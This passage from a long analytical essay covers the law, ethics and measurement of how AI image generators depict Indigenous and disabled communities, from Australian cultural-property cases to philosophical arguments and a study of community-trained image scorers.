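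*Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998) tested whether the clan had rights of its own. Johnny Bulun Bulun, a Ganalbingu artist from Arnhem Land, had painted magpie geese and water lilies at a waterhole that is central to his people's beliefs. A company printed the design on fabric and admitted infringement after he sued. George Milpurrurru, also a claimant in the carpet case, asked the court to recognise that the Ganalbingu people owned the copyright in equity, meaning that the artist held it partly for them.

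The judge refused because the Copyright Act gave ownership to the author, and one man had painted the picture. But he found that Bulun Bulun owed his people a fiduciary duty, a strict legal obligation to act in their interest. The artist must not exploit the painting contrary to Ganalbingu law, and must take reasonable steps against outsiders who infringe its copyright. If Bulun Bulun had failed to act, the clan might have been able to sue in his place, but he had acted, so the clan needed no further remedy.

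Neither case helps much against an AI picture in a general Aboriginal style. The duty in *Bulun Bulun* falls on the artist and concerns a painting in which he owns copyright. His heirs could rely on both cases if a model closely reproduced his painting of a waterhole, but a claim over an invented waterhole would fail because the model would not have copied his painting.

### Laws on secrets and false claims

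Two other kinds of law depend less on copying. In *Foster v Mountford* (1976), Pitjantjatjara men asked a court in the Northern Territory to stop the sale there of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford. The book revealed religious secrets that men had told him in confidence decades earlier. The court temporarily blocked the sale because disclosure to women, children and uninitiated men could damage the community.

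The men did not need to own copyright in the book because they were protecting information. The same reasoning could apply to a generated video that revealed that information in entirely new pictures. But the men had to show that Mountford had received the information in confidence. A developer that scraped the secrets from an old website could argue that it had never promised anyone confidentiality and that the secrets were already public.

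Consumer law applies to what a seller claims about a product. In 2019 an Australian court fined Birubi Art, a souvenir wholesaler, A$2.3 million for misleading buyers into thinking that Aboriginal people in Australia had made boomerangs, didgeridoos and other goods produced in Indonesia. The case did not depend on any artist's design. A shop that sold AI-generated dot paintings as the work of an Aboriginal artist would face a similar risk, regardless of the model or its training data. An honest label such as "AI-generated, Aboriginal style" would probably solve the shop's legal problem without addressing the artists' complaint.

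The trade in imitations is much older than image models. According to EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control* (2026), Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that buyers spent at least A$250 million on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art and crafts in 2019–20. Up to A$54 million of that went on products by non-Indigenous makers. None of that was due to AI, but AI makes the designs cheaper to produce.

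### A law for one haka, and a long negotiation

New Zealand has a law about a single cultural work, the haka "Ka Mate". Te Rauparaha, a chief of Ngāti Toa Rangatira, composed it in about 1820, and the country's rugby team later made it famous. Any copyright in it would have expired long ago. The Haka Ka Mate Attribution Act 2014, which followed from the settlement of the tribe's historical claims against the Crown, recognises the haka as a treasure of Ngāti Toa.

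Anyone who publishes "Ka Mate" commercially, communicates it to the public or shows a film that includes it must state that Te Rauparaha composed it and was a chief of Ngāti Toa. Parliament exempted live performance, education, criticism and news reporting. If someone omits the statement, the tribe can ask a court to declare that it was required, but the Act provides no damages.

The Act would probably apply to an AI-generated video of a team performing "Ka Mate", because the duty to credit the tribe depends on what the video contains. It is one of the few laws in this field that would work on AI outputs without much adaptation. But the tribe would be entitled only to a credit, and couldn't stop a company from using the haka in a cartoon to sell juice. The Act also covers only one haka in one country, and a parliament would need to pass a great many such acts to cover every ceremony, song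 and design.

A treaty could do this more generally. Since 2001, a committee of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, copyright and similar rights, has discussed protection for genetic resources, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions. WIPO's members adopted a treaty in May 2024, and Malawi was the first country to ratify it. The treaty requires patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources, such as plants, and of associated traditional knowledge, but it does not cover designs or dances.

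The talks on traditional cultural expressions have produced draft articles but no treaty. Governments disagree about whether an agreement should be binding, who should benefit and what should remain free for everyone to use. One proposal would grade protection by how widely an expression has already spread. A people would get the strongest rights over secret or sacred expressions, and perhaps only a right to credit for widely known ones. This grading would suit image models fairly well, because developers' rules now treat secret or sacred expressions the same as widely known ones.

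### Where matters stood in late 2026

At the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' panel on AI in July 2026, most speakers discussed data, but some also discussed outputs. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament warned of stereotypical and harmful representation in AI outputs, according to the United Nations transcript. Australia's speaker, a Kombumerri diplomat, said the risks included outputs that fail to reflect cultural context or community authority, and that Australia supported stronger protection for cultural knowledge and clearer redress for harm. A legal scholar from Russia proposed an international complaints mechanism for violations involving AI.

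The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus told the panel that clicking a box to accept terms that many people have not read or understood can't count as consent, because both the knowledge and the decision are collective. It asked the Expert Mechanism for specific guidance on AI. In its statement, *19th Session* (2026), the European Union supported free, prior and informed consent and Indigenous data governance, then asked how states could best make Indigenous peoples genuine partners, which suggested that it had no detailed answer. The discussion was to feed into the Expert Mechanism's annual report to the UN Human Rights Council, which can advise governments but not compel them.

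Australia is closer to legislating, mostly about copyright. Its government has ruled out an exception that would let AI companies mine text and data without permission, and it repeated that decision in the response quoted in Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026). In September 2026 the attorney-general said the government preferred voluntary licensing, according to EconoTimes.

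Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). In October, the committee urged the government to review copyright settings because companies were training models overseas on Australian work without paying for it. One of its chairs, Senator Jonno Duniam, said that copyright holders needed control over their material as well as compensation (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026).

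The committee tabled its final report on 24 November with more than 40 recommendations, none of which is yet law (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). In Recommendation 31, the committee asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators and rights holders to get paid when companies train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, writes that the committee also made related recommendations for transparency about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses. She adds that the committee did not explain how payment would work, and that the government expects to have draft legislation in early 2027.

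Payment would help Aboriginal artists who own copyright. It would do less for a clan, because IP Australia, the government's intellectual property office, says that Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) is not a legal right under Australian law, although existing rights protect parts of it. A scheme that pays "rights holders" would therefore not pay the holders of a story or design unless Parliament first gave them a right. Payment also assumes that they agree to the use. Bansal sees a tension between the committee's approach and a possible class action that Shine Lawyers began investigating four days before the report, since a payment scheme lets training go ahead for a fee, while the plaintiffs would argue that training needed consent. The consent argument is more useful to a people that wants to keep a ceremony out of a model altogether.

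A law protecting people from AI likenesses could help in other cases. It would plausibly let a real elder object to a video that used his face, and Parliament could extend it to families who object to new pictures of dead relatives. If it protected only identifiable people, as such laws usually do, it would not cover Bush Legend, because his face is not a real person's. The complaint about him is that he looks Aboriginal.

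The separate ICIP legislation that the Australian government has promised is the law most likely to fill these gaps. The government has appointed a First Nations expert group to help prepare it, and Okely expects it to address fake art and misrepresentation of culture as well as economic loss. If Parliament gave traditional owners a right to sue over the unauthorised use of a design or story, they would not need to prove that a developer copied a particular painting. Such a law would still be hard to apply to an invented design, which has no traditional owners.

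### How far free expression limits such rights

A legal right to control how others depict a group would restrict what people may draw, write and film. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most countries, protects expression in any medium, including art. States may restrict it only by law, and only where necessary for listed purposes, such as respecting the rights or reputations of others. Similarly, article 46 of the UN Declaration requires anyone exercising the Declaration's rights to respect everyone's human rights and fundamental freedoms.

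Sacredness alone is unlikely to justify a ban. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said that laws against showing disrespect for a religion are incompatible with it, except where the expression incites discrimination, hostility or violence. A Muslim community therefore could not use the covenant to obtain a general ban on pictures of the Prophet Muhammad. An Indigenous people that wanted to keep a secret would have a stronger case, because it could claim a breach of confidence rather than an insult to belief.

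US law limits such control even more strictly. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a rule against registering trademarks that disparage people. The rule was meant to protect groups from insult, but it had stopped the leader of The Slants, an Asian American rock band, from registering the band's name, which was chosen to reclaim a slur. Courts would probably also strike down a ban on disrespectful AI pictures of a people, though Congress could still punish fraud, as it does when someone falsely sells goods as Native American-made.

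Other legal systems leave more room for complaints about depictions. Australia's Racial Discrimination Act makes it unlawful to do something in public that is reasonably likely to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate people because of their race, but it exempts artistic work done reasonably and in good faith. In *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that negative stereotyping of an ethnic group, if serious enough, can affect its members' sense of identity and so their right to private life. But the court ruled against the applicant, a man of Roma origin who had complained about passages in a scholarly book and two dictionaries. These tests might cover a degrading AI picture, but almost certainly not a flattering one with the wrong body paint.

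These limits apply mainly to governments. A novelist can object if a state forbids her to invent an Aboriginal character, but OpenAI may decline to draw one, just as a publisher may decline a manuscript. A developer may therefore adopt many community protocols that a parliament could not lawfully impose on everyone.

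## By what right could a community set rules for its own depiction?

A developer is free to adopt a community's rules, but it may reasonably ask why it should. Philosophers have offered at least four arguments for giving a community some control over its culture or image, based on self-government, the interests a decision affects, the closeness that shared practices create, and harm. Most of these philosophers had things like headdresses, murals or elections in mind, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to AI pictures.

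"Control" can also take several forms. The weakest are correction of mistakes and attribution, meaning credit to the community as the source of a design or story. A hearing obliges the developer to listen and give reasons before it decides. A vote gives the community a share in the decision, and a veto lets it stop a depiction whatever anyone else wants. An argument can justify a hearing without coming close to justifying a veto.

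### Self-government

The simplest argument runs as follows:

1. A people has a right to govern its own affairs.
2. Its public image is one of those affairs.
3. Therefore, a people has a right to govern its public image.

The UN Declaration recognises Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination, so few governments would openly dispute that right. The claim that it extends to a community's public image is more doubtful. One of the claim's defenders is the Canadian film-maker Loretta Todd, who in 1990 defined cultural appropriation as the opposite of cultural autonomy. She thought appropriation happens when someone else becomes the accepted expert on your experience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Cultural Heritage* (2018).

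A people's claim to control its image is hard to justify because that image exists mostly in what other people say and draw. France governs itself, but it has no right to approve American films about Paris. A government that could approve every picture of its people could also suppress pictures of its own abuses.

But France can respond with its own depictions through its broadcasters, publishers and film industry, so a silly film about Paris is one among thousands. A language group of a few hundred people has far fewer such outlets, and most strangers may see only outsiders' depictions of it.

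Carnegy-Arbuthnott (2025), in *Cultural Appropriation and Group Ownership Claims*, argues from this kind of imbalance. She starts with everyone's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves. Normally this doesn't entitle anyone to stop strangers from using a style, because strangers have an interest in creative borrowing. But where stereotypes have taken much of that control away from an oppressed group, she argues, its members can claim a form of ownership. They can then say "don't use that, it's ours" without proving that the particular use harms them.

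This ownership resembles owning land in Scotland, where the public may cross most private land without asking. Carnegy-Arbuthnott suggests that outsiders could use a style freely unless members of the group object. An image generator could allow a design by default and block it once its holders complained. That would suit artistic styles better than secrets, because a secret has already been revealed by the time anyone complains. She also suggests that the group might still claim attribution where outsiders may use the style.

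Self-government therefore gives a people a strong claim to decide what it reveals, which could include a veto over the release of restricted stories and designs. It gives them a much weaker claim over pictures that use nothing they have withheld, probably only a right to be heard. The argument also fits the Sámi, who have parliaments, better than it fits blind people in Kenya, who do not govern themselves as a people.

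### Affected interests

Blind Kenyans could appeal instead to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should share in making it. Fung and Gray point out in their introduction to a book on the principle that many theories of democracy start from the citizens of a fixed territory. The all-affected principle suits image generators better because it starts from a decision's consequences, and a company in California can set rules for pictures of people in Nairobi.

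The argument then needs only the factual premise that rules about depiction affect the people depicted. That is easy to accept here, since pictures can reinforce or weaken the prejudice against educating blind people.

But the principle includes far more people than its supporters may want. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out a circularity in his 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. Nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until they know what it will be, and that depends partly on who takes part. If a company's engineers never put body paint on the agenda, no decision about body paint affects anyone. Goodin concluded that the principle, applied consistently, must include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible question might affect, which is practically everybody. Users, viewers, rival artists and neighbouring peoples with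 similar designs would all get a vote on the elder's body paint, and they would outvote the clan.

One reply is to give more weight to those with more at stake. Angell and Huseby discuss several ways of doing this in *The All Affected Principle*. One is to give people more voting weight the more a decision affects their interests. Another, proposed by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, is to give everyone the same total voting power and let them choose how to divide it across decisions. A clan could then use all its votes on one design, while most users would use theirs on other things.

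Even that might not protect the clan. If 500 clan members each used a whole vote on the design, a billion users who each used a millionth of a vote would still outvote them, 1,000 to 500. Weighting votes by stake would protect the clan better, but someone would have to measure how much a sacred design matters to a clan and how much a refused picture matters to a novelist.

Goodin also suggests a more practical approach. In *Global democracy* (Goodin, 2010), he points out that universal voting came late within countries, after earlier steps had limited rulers' arbitrary power and made them accountable. This is his reply to people who dismiss "one person, one vote for all affected" as wildly unrealistic at the global level. For a developer, comparable steps might be to publish its rules on depiction, give reasons for them and answer complaints from the people depicted. The all-affected principle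 thus supports a hearing now and perhaps a vote later, but it can't support a veto for one community, because other people's interests count too.

### Group intimacy

Nguyen and Strohl, in *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups* (2019), offer an argument that gives the community a special place. It has roughly this form:

1. Some shared practices, such as rituals and ways of dressing, express and strengthen a group's sense of common identity.
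2. People who share such a practice may decide how far outsiders can use it.
3. The group has asked outsiders not to use it.
4. Therefore, outsiders have a reason not to use it.

Nguyen and Strohl compare the group to a couple with love letters. The couple may keep the letters private, show them to friends or publish them, and others should respect the choice without demanding a justification. Similarly, someone who says "please don't touch me" doesn't need to give a reason, such as that touching gives her hives.

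The argument explains why people complain about borrowed rituals and hairstyles but hardly ever about borrowed farming terraces or roundabouts, which do little to bind a group together. Nguyen and Strohl think oppression adds weight to a request. A Native American tribe that asks outsiders not to perform its traditional music has a stronger claim than Christians who ask a secular choir not to sing a hymn.

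The resulting reason is pro tanto, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it. On this view, an atheist tourist who takes Communion after the priest has asked non-Catholics to refrain does something wrong, but a comedian who mocks Communion may be justified, because satire can serve worthwhile artistic or political aims.

Carnegy-Arbuthnott doubts that intimacy requires this much control. Many couples call each other "babe" without making the word less intimate for the others. If a group performs a practice in public, outsiders can copy it while members continue to share its meaning with each other.

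Dodd (2021) partly answers this objection in *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness*. He holds that outsiders breach a group's intimacy only if their act makes the practice less able to create closeness. Publishing a couple's letters does this because the letters were meant for two people. Body paint that only initiated people may see could plausibly lose some of its meaning if pictures of it were everywhere. A style of painting that artists already sell to the public is more like "babe", a pet name that can still create closeness between a couple when other people use it.

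Nguyen and Strohl wrote mainly about borrowed styles. They set aside "subject appropriation", or taking another group as one's subject matter, although they thought their account was a promising start for analysing it. Their account gives quite different results for different AI pictures.

A picture of Aboriginal commuters at a bus stop uses no intimate practice, so it doesn't breach the community's intimacy. An accurate picture of a festival held in a public square usually doesn't either. A couple can keep their letters private, but they can't stop a neighbour from mentioning that they held hands in the street. A community also can't use intimacy to block a true picture of its poverty or of a crime by its leaders.

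Looking at a restricted ceremony without permission is itself a violation, just as reading someone else's love letters is, so accuracy does not excuse a picture of the ceremony.

The theory doesn't fit invented ceremonies well. Making one up is like forging love letters and publishing them in the couple's name. The couple would be right to be angry, but mainly because the letters are false. The natural remedy is a correction, or a rule against presenting inventions as real.

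Group intimacy therefore supports giving a community something close to a veto over depictions of its restricted practices, though strong enough reasons could override it. It supports very little control over factual portrayals of ordinary life.

### Offence, harm and inequality

Nobody needs a theory of group rights to think that pictures should not seriously hurt people without good reason. If some depictions do hurt communities in this way, and community members are well placed to recognise which ones, developers should listen to them and restrict those depictions.

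The philosopher James Young bases part of his account on what Joel Feinberg called profound offence, which strikes at a person's core values or sense of self. Nguyen and Strohl cite one of his examples, George Southwell's murals in the Parliament Buildings in Victoria, British Columbia. One mural shows a bare-breasted Indigenous woman helping to build a colonial fort. Another, *Justice*, shows an Indigenous person before a colonial judge.

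Young thinks that profound offence gives a reason to consider an act wrong, but he weighs it against the act's social value and freedom of expression. He also considers the time and place, how far members of the group tolerate the act, and whether the offence is reasonable, a distinction he discusses in *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts*. Without that distinction, nationalists could block an honest picture of a massacre by saying that it wounded them deeply. Someone other than the offended group has to judge whether the offence is reasonable, so Young's account does not support an automatic veto.

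Matthes puts more emphasis on inequality. *Cultural Appropriation Without Cultural Essentialism?* (Matthes, 2016) draws on the idea of epistemic injustice, which includes giving people less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. In Carnegy-Arbuthnott's account of his argument, a dominant group that misrepresents a marginalised one can create something like what the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins calls a "controlling image". Audiences come to expect the stereotype, and then find it harder to take members seriously when they describe their culture differently.

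Matthes argues that accurate portrayals can do harm too, by adding to the credibility that audiences already give outsiders and further reducing the credibility of insiders. Even if Bush Legend, the invented Aboriginal presenter, had got every fact about snakes right, he could still have led viewers to rely on a man in New Zealand to learn about Aboriginal Australia. Audiences might be more willing to listen to real Aboriginal presenters if those presenters had a visible part in making such videos.

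Young objects that misrepresentation by insiders can also be harmful, so the wrong may not depend on who made the picture. Matthes can reply that inequality changes the effect of misrepresentation. A Swiss tourist board that fills its brochures with cows silences no one, but an outsider's picture of Aboriginal people may reinforce a prejudice that already keeps them from being heard.

Matthes later proposed a broader account, in which appropriation is wrong when it worsens or manifests oppression. *New Objections to Cultural Appropriation in the Arts* (Young 2021) rejected this account. The encyclopedia reports Young's objection that all sorts of unobjectionable things manifest oppression. Matthes conceded the point and narrowed the account to acts that both embody oppression and draw attention to it.

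These accounts mostly support a general harm rule that covers more than hatred. It could forbid passing off invented ceremonies as real, exposing restricted material, and repeating stereotypes that damage a group's standing. No community would need a veto, but a developer could not apply the rule well without asking communities, because outsiders often misjudge what hurts. Swiss and Ugandan evaluators, for example, reacted very differently to stereotyped pictures of their own countries.

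Carnegy-Arbuthnott raises a difficulty for any rule that requires proof of harm. It's hard to trace damage to a single picture, and prejudice makes marginalised people less likely to be believed when they try. A developer could respond by shifting the burden of proof, so that once a community objected to a depiction, the developer would presume it was harmful unless there was a good reason to allow it. This would give the community more than a right to be heard, but others could still defend the picture.

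### Culture as shared and mixed

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah rejects the idea that a culture's products belong to that culture. In *Whose Culture Is It, Anyway?*, a chapter of his 2006 book *Cosmopolitanism*, he points out that artists take ideas from everywhere. Picasso, a Spaniard, learned from a Vili carving from the Congo that Matisse showed him at the home of Gertrude Stein, an American.

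Appiah also asks why Nigeria should own Nok sculptures, which a vanished civilisation made more than two thousand years before Nigeria existed. He accepts that the government should look after them, but as a trustee for humanity. He argues that art matters to individuals, and that their interest in it extends beyond the art of their own people.

This is persuasive about ancient sculptures, but less so about a living clan that has held a design for generations and still has rules for its use, because nobody has to guess at the clan's connection with the design. Appiah's case also depends on the value of seeing great art. Blocking an AI-generated picture of a ceremony deprives a user of less than keeping a museum visitor from seeing a Nok head, because Nok people made the head, while the picture may show nothing that any people made.

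*The Impact of Real Colonialism on Colonialism "Lite"* (2006), a reply to Appiah on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, objects that he treats the death of cultures as natural and overlooks its political and economic causes. On this view, cultural rights are meant to correct existing inequalities and right past wrongs. This fairly answers anyone who thinks borrowing takes place between equals, but it doesn't show which rights would correct the inequalities.

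The anthropologist Michael Brown worries about how community control over culture would affect everyone else. In a 1998 essay (Brown), he argued that proposals to extend copyright to whole cultures often rest on romantic assumptions and ignore how weak the public domain already is. He developed the argument in *Who Owns Native Culture?* (Brown, 2003). He fears that if Indigenous peoples gained a legal right to control their cultural content, other groups would demand the same, including some with destructive aims, so he prefers case-by-case negotiation.

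Greaves (2005), in a review of *Who Owns Native Culture?*, replies that governments could judge such copycat claims on their merits. He notes that international agreements already treat Indigenous peoples as a distinct category, even if borderline cases remain. He also thinks a broad new property right is very unlikely, since powerful countries would not support a limit on what their companies can exploit.

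Brown objects mainly to legal monopolies, so his argument leaves room for voluntary protocols. A New York Times reviewer, quoted in *Book Review and Chapter* (2003), described his position as a "middle road" of informal norms of decency and respect. A developer that agreed not to generate a clan's restricted designs would be following such a norm. The designs' legal status would not change, and a historian could still write about them. But a few image generators may soon produce a large share of the world's pictures, and a rule that all of them followed could restrict expression almost as much as a law.

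### History, satire and criticism

A community's wish to look good can conflict with other people's need to tell the truth about it. A Dalit activist might want a picture of priests turning her family away from a temple. The priests belong to a community too, and they might prefer a picture that left the incident out. If every community could veto its own portrayal, the priests could block her picture.

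None of the four arguments supports that result. The activist is also affected, her picture doesn't have to show any intimate practice, and suppressing it would protect the stronger party. Cases are harder when criticism has to show the restricted practice itself, such as when someone says that a secret rite injures children. The community's reason for secrecy would still matter, but preventing injury would normally matter more.

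Historians have a weaker but real interest. According to The Montana Professor (2005), Brown's book describes Hopi attempts to retrieve photographs of secret rituals from outside archives. Someone studying the rituals would lose evidence if the photographs became unavailable. An AI imitation is not evidence of what happened, and a historian who published it as a record would mislead readers. Historians therefore have a stronger case for access to archives than to image generators, although a clearly labelled reconstruction can help in teaching.

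### The charge of essentialism

A community protocol needs some idea of who belongs to the community and what its culture is. Critics call this essentialism, the assumption that all true members of a culture share a fixed core. The political philosopher Alan Patten describes the problem as a dilemma for multiculturalism. If the theory assumes that cultures have fixed boundaries, it is false and may be unfair to people at the edges. If it doesn't, it is unclear how anyone can make claims on a culture's behalf.

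Official images can do this kind of damage even when everyone follows the rules. Bill Reid's bronze sculpture *The Spirit of Haida Gwaii* became a symbol of Canada and appeared on its twenty-dollar bill. Reid was of Haida and Scots descent, and the philosopher Dominic McIver Lopes says that the protocols of consultation and permission were fully followed. But another Haida artist, Michael Nicoll Yahgulanaas, worried that Canada's embrace of the sculpture would fix ideas of how Haida art should look. A developer that trained its model on one set of community-approved pictures could repeat the problem on a much larger scale.

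Protocols need not define a culture. A clan can say who may use a particular design without saying what makes someone a real member of a wider people. Forbidding a few designs also leaves artists freer than prescribing how an elder should look, and the clan can revise the list. Leaving image models without protocols would do little to prevent essentialism, since the models often reduce cultures to stereotypes.

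### Respecting a rule without sharing it

Community protocols require only deference, which means that outsiders have a reason to respect a norm even if it isn't true for everyone. A visitor can take off her shoes in a mosque, for example, without believing that the floor is holy. The protocols don't require relativism, which here means the view that a norm is right because a group holds it.

Relativism would be a poor foundation for protocols. Suppose some engineers believe that anything on the public internet is free to use. If a group's norms are right because the group holds them, the engineers are right by their own standards, and a clan whose ceremony they scraped can only reply that it has different standards. To say that the engineers wronged it, the clan needs a principle that applies to both groups, such as "don't expose what people share in confidence unless you have a good reason".

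The clan's protocol then shows where this principle applies. Outsiders could not know that a pattern of white lines was restricted unless someone told them. They can accept the clan's word on that without accepting its beliefs about ancestors.

Nguyen and Strohl say that a group's decision sometimes settles whether outsiders have breached its intimacy. Their view isn't relativist, though it can sound that way, because they mean the duty to respect such decisions to bind everyone. Anyone can see, for example, why a couple should decide who reads their letters. Nguyen and Strohl also don't think outsiders must automatically obey any member who objects, since other members may disagree.

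Dodd argues that even a whole group can be mistaken about a breach. In his invented example, Nancy is offended when her friend Zadie copies her style of home decoration. Dodd thinks Nancy is wrong, because her home means as much to her as before. Still, he regards a group's wishes as an extremely good guide. On his view, a developer should follow a community's protocol because the community probably knows best, whereas for Nguyen and Strohl the reason is that the decision partly belongs to the community. The two views would lead to different decisions only when the developer has good evidence that the community is mistaken, which will be rare with a secret ceremony.

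Deference, unlike relativism, also allows exceptions. Many Muslims object to any picture of the Prophet Muhammad, which gives a user who wants one as a joke a reason not to ask for it. A teacher who wants to discuss a medieval Persian miniature of the Prophet, painted for a Muslim court, has a much better reason to show it.

How much weight a protocol deserves also depends on how much it restricts users. Leaving one clan's markings out of a video restricts a user very little, since he can still show an elder in everyday clothes. A rule against showing Aboriginal people at all would restrict users far more, including Aboriginal users who want to see themselves in the pictures.

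## Do a community's own standards judge images better than general ones?

Dodd's view depends on a community usually knowing best, and three projects published in 2026 offer some evidence on whether that holds for AI pictures. A team from Microsoft and elsewhere trained a program on ratings from disability organisations and compared it with general measures of image quality. Another team, mostly from Microsoft, wrote checklists with blind people in the UK and residents of two Indian states. Google DeepMind and several universities had students in Ghana, Nigeria and India look for harmful pictures. In all three projects, community members objected to things that the general tools missed. But the measured advantage of community standards was sometimes small, and none of the projects was designed to study an Indigenous people's standards.

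### Four hundred photographs

Someone has to define good representation of a community before anyone can measure it. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes how three organisations each built a Community Library, a collection of 400 real photographs showing how its community wants to be seen. The organisations were Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa and the Short Stature Society of Kenya, both Kenyan, and Little People of America.

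Microsoft picked blindness and dwarfism because image models drew them especially badly. Two disability experts had checked pictures generated from 662 prompts covering ten types of disability, and found more faults in those of blind people and people with dwarfism. General measures of quality may therefore look worse in this project than they would for a community that image models already draw well.

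One person from each organisation led the work, three days a week for three months. Each lead picked about ten photographs, explained them, narrowed the explanations down to a few themes and consulted members. Then the lead filled the library theme by theme. The researchers capped the library at 400 photographs to limit the leads' work, and wanted the photographs spread evenly so that no theme would dominate a model trained on them. A library with five themes of four sub-themes each would have about 20 photographs per sub-theme. For every photograph, the lead wrote why it was a good representation and drew boxes around up to five important people or objects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned the photograph and the explanation into a prompt.

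Many of the chosen images countered a stereotype. The lead from the Short Stature Society chose a photograph of three footballers playing a game, because people assume that footballers need to be tall. The lead from the blind organisation chose two girls in school uniform using digital braille devices. He had struggled to find any picture online that didn't show the usual white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog.

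The American lead said she would feel validated if some AI images still showed strangers staring at people with dwarfism, because life isn't yet perfect for them and she took some pride in that history. This is one person's view, but it is some evidence against the fear that communities would use control over their image merely to flatter themselves.

The organisations also kept some control over the photographs, many of which show identifiable people, including children. *Terms of Care* (2026) describes a modular licence that communities in the same project used to write their own terms of use for their libraries.

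### Predicting a rating

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* describes the next stage, in which the researchers built a Community Scorer for each organisation. Each scorer is a program that predicts how a community would rate a generated picture.

The researchers drew 100 prompts at random from each library, spread evenly over its themes, and gave each prompt to three image models from OpenAI, Google and Stability AI, producing about 300 pictures per community. The lead alone rated each picture from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), on the view that months of consultation had given the lead authority to speak for the members.

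Leads gave each picture a single overall rating. The researchers had tried asking them to compare two pictures, but leads could not say whether it was worse to draw a disabled person as a child or to leave the disability out. They also found it hard to separate representation from image quality. An overall rating let them decide what mattered most. The lead from the blind organisation, for example, would rate a picture highly if it respectfully showed a learner with both hands on a device in an inclusive Kenyan classroom, even if the device was slightly wrong. A reviewer who checked only for accuracy would mark that picture down.

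A scorer is a function of two things, the picture *x* and the prompt *p*:

*φ*(*x*, *p*) = *s*

Here *s* is the predicted rating. Each community has its own *φ*, because the researchers wanted to keep the communities' standards separate instead of averaging them. To train a scorer, they chose the *φ* that minimized the average loss, *L*(*φ*(*x*, *p*), *r*), over the pictures the lead had rated, where *r* is the lead's rating.

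The scorer is a language model that can also read pictures, and it rates each one from 1 to 5. The loss depends on the probability the model assigned to the lead's score. Suppose the lead gave a picture 2. If the model assigned "2" a probability of 10%, the loss is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. If training raises that probability to 80%, the loss falls to about 0.2. Over many such corrections, the model's scores become more like the lead's.

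The researchers used Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model, and each training run took at most three hours and 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Building a scorer therefore requires little besides the community's time.

### How often the scorer agreed with the lead

For the test, the researchers wrote 40 plain prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking" and "A politician with dwarfism at work". They generated new pictures from the prompts, and the same leads rated 90 to 120 of these per community. The researchers then compared the leads' ratings with those of the scorer and several general measures.

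They reported the agreement mainly as Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose a lead ranks four pictures A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a scorer ranks them B, A, C, D. Of the six possible pairs, the scorer puts five in the same order as the lead and reverses one, A and B. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which here is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and a scorer that guesses will get a tau near 0.

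The main results were as follows.

| Measure | Blind people, Kenya | People of short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LLaVAScore (match between picture and prompt) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| CAIRE (cultural relevance) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| HPSv2 (what people in general prefer) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CLIPScore (match between picture and prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
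| Phi-4-Multimodal without the training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.50 would mean that the scorer ordered 75 pairs in 100 the same way as the lead. The 0.22 for blind Kenyans, a modest result for three months of work, would mean about 61 pairs in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

The untrained model, Phi-4-Multimodal, did no better than chance, even though its instructions described the community. The trained scorer clearly beat it in all three cases. But Phi-4-Multimodal came out in early 2025 and was small even then. The researchers did not test a leading model as an untrained judge, and one from late 2026 might do much better.

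LLaVAScore, which also uses a model to check whether a picture matches its prompt, was the best general measure overall, though CAIRE narrowly beat it for the blind community. The Community Scorer did better than LLaVAScore in all three communities, but the gaps could be due to chance. The probabilities of gaps that large arising by chance were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. Making three comparisons gives three chances of a lucky result, so a common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, and none of the probabilities was below the resulting 0.017. A real advantage is still plausible because the Community Scorer was ahead in every community, and a test with more pictures could settle the question.

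The HPSv2 results are the most relevant to who should set the standard. HPSv2 is based on many people's choices between pictures, so it comes closest in the test to the general public's taste. It did worse than the Community Scorer everywhere and barely beat chance for Kenyans of short stature. But HPSv2 measures what people find attractive, not what they think is a fair portrayal of someone with dwarfism. A panel of ordinary Kenyans asked whether the portrayals were fair might agree with the lead more often.

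The experiment lacks the most informative comparison, which would be with the same model trained on 300 ratings by outsiders. The Community Scorer had two advantages over its rivals. It had learned from a community's ratings, and those ratings came from the same person whose ratings it had to predict. If a model trained on outsiders' ratings predicted the lead's nearly as well, much of the benefit would come from having ratings of pictures of disabled people at all, whoever gave them. There is some reason to expect that it would do worse, because Thieme and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters from outside a region tended to favour exaggerated, stereotypical pictures of it and overlook realistic ones.

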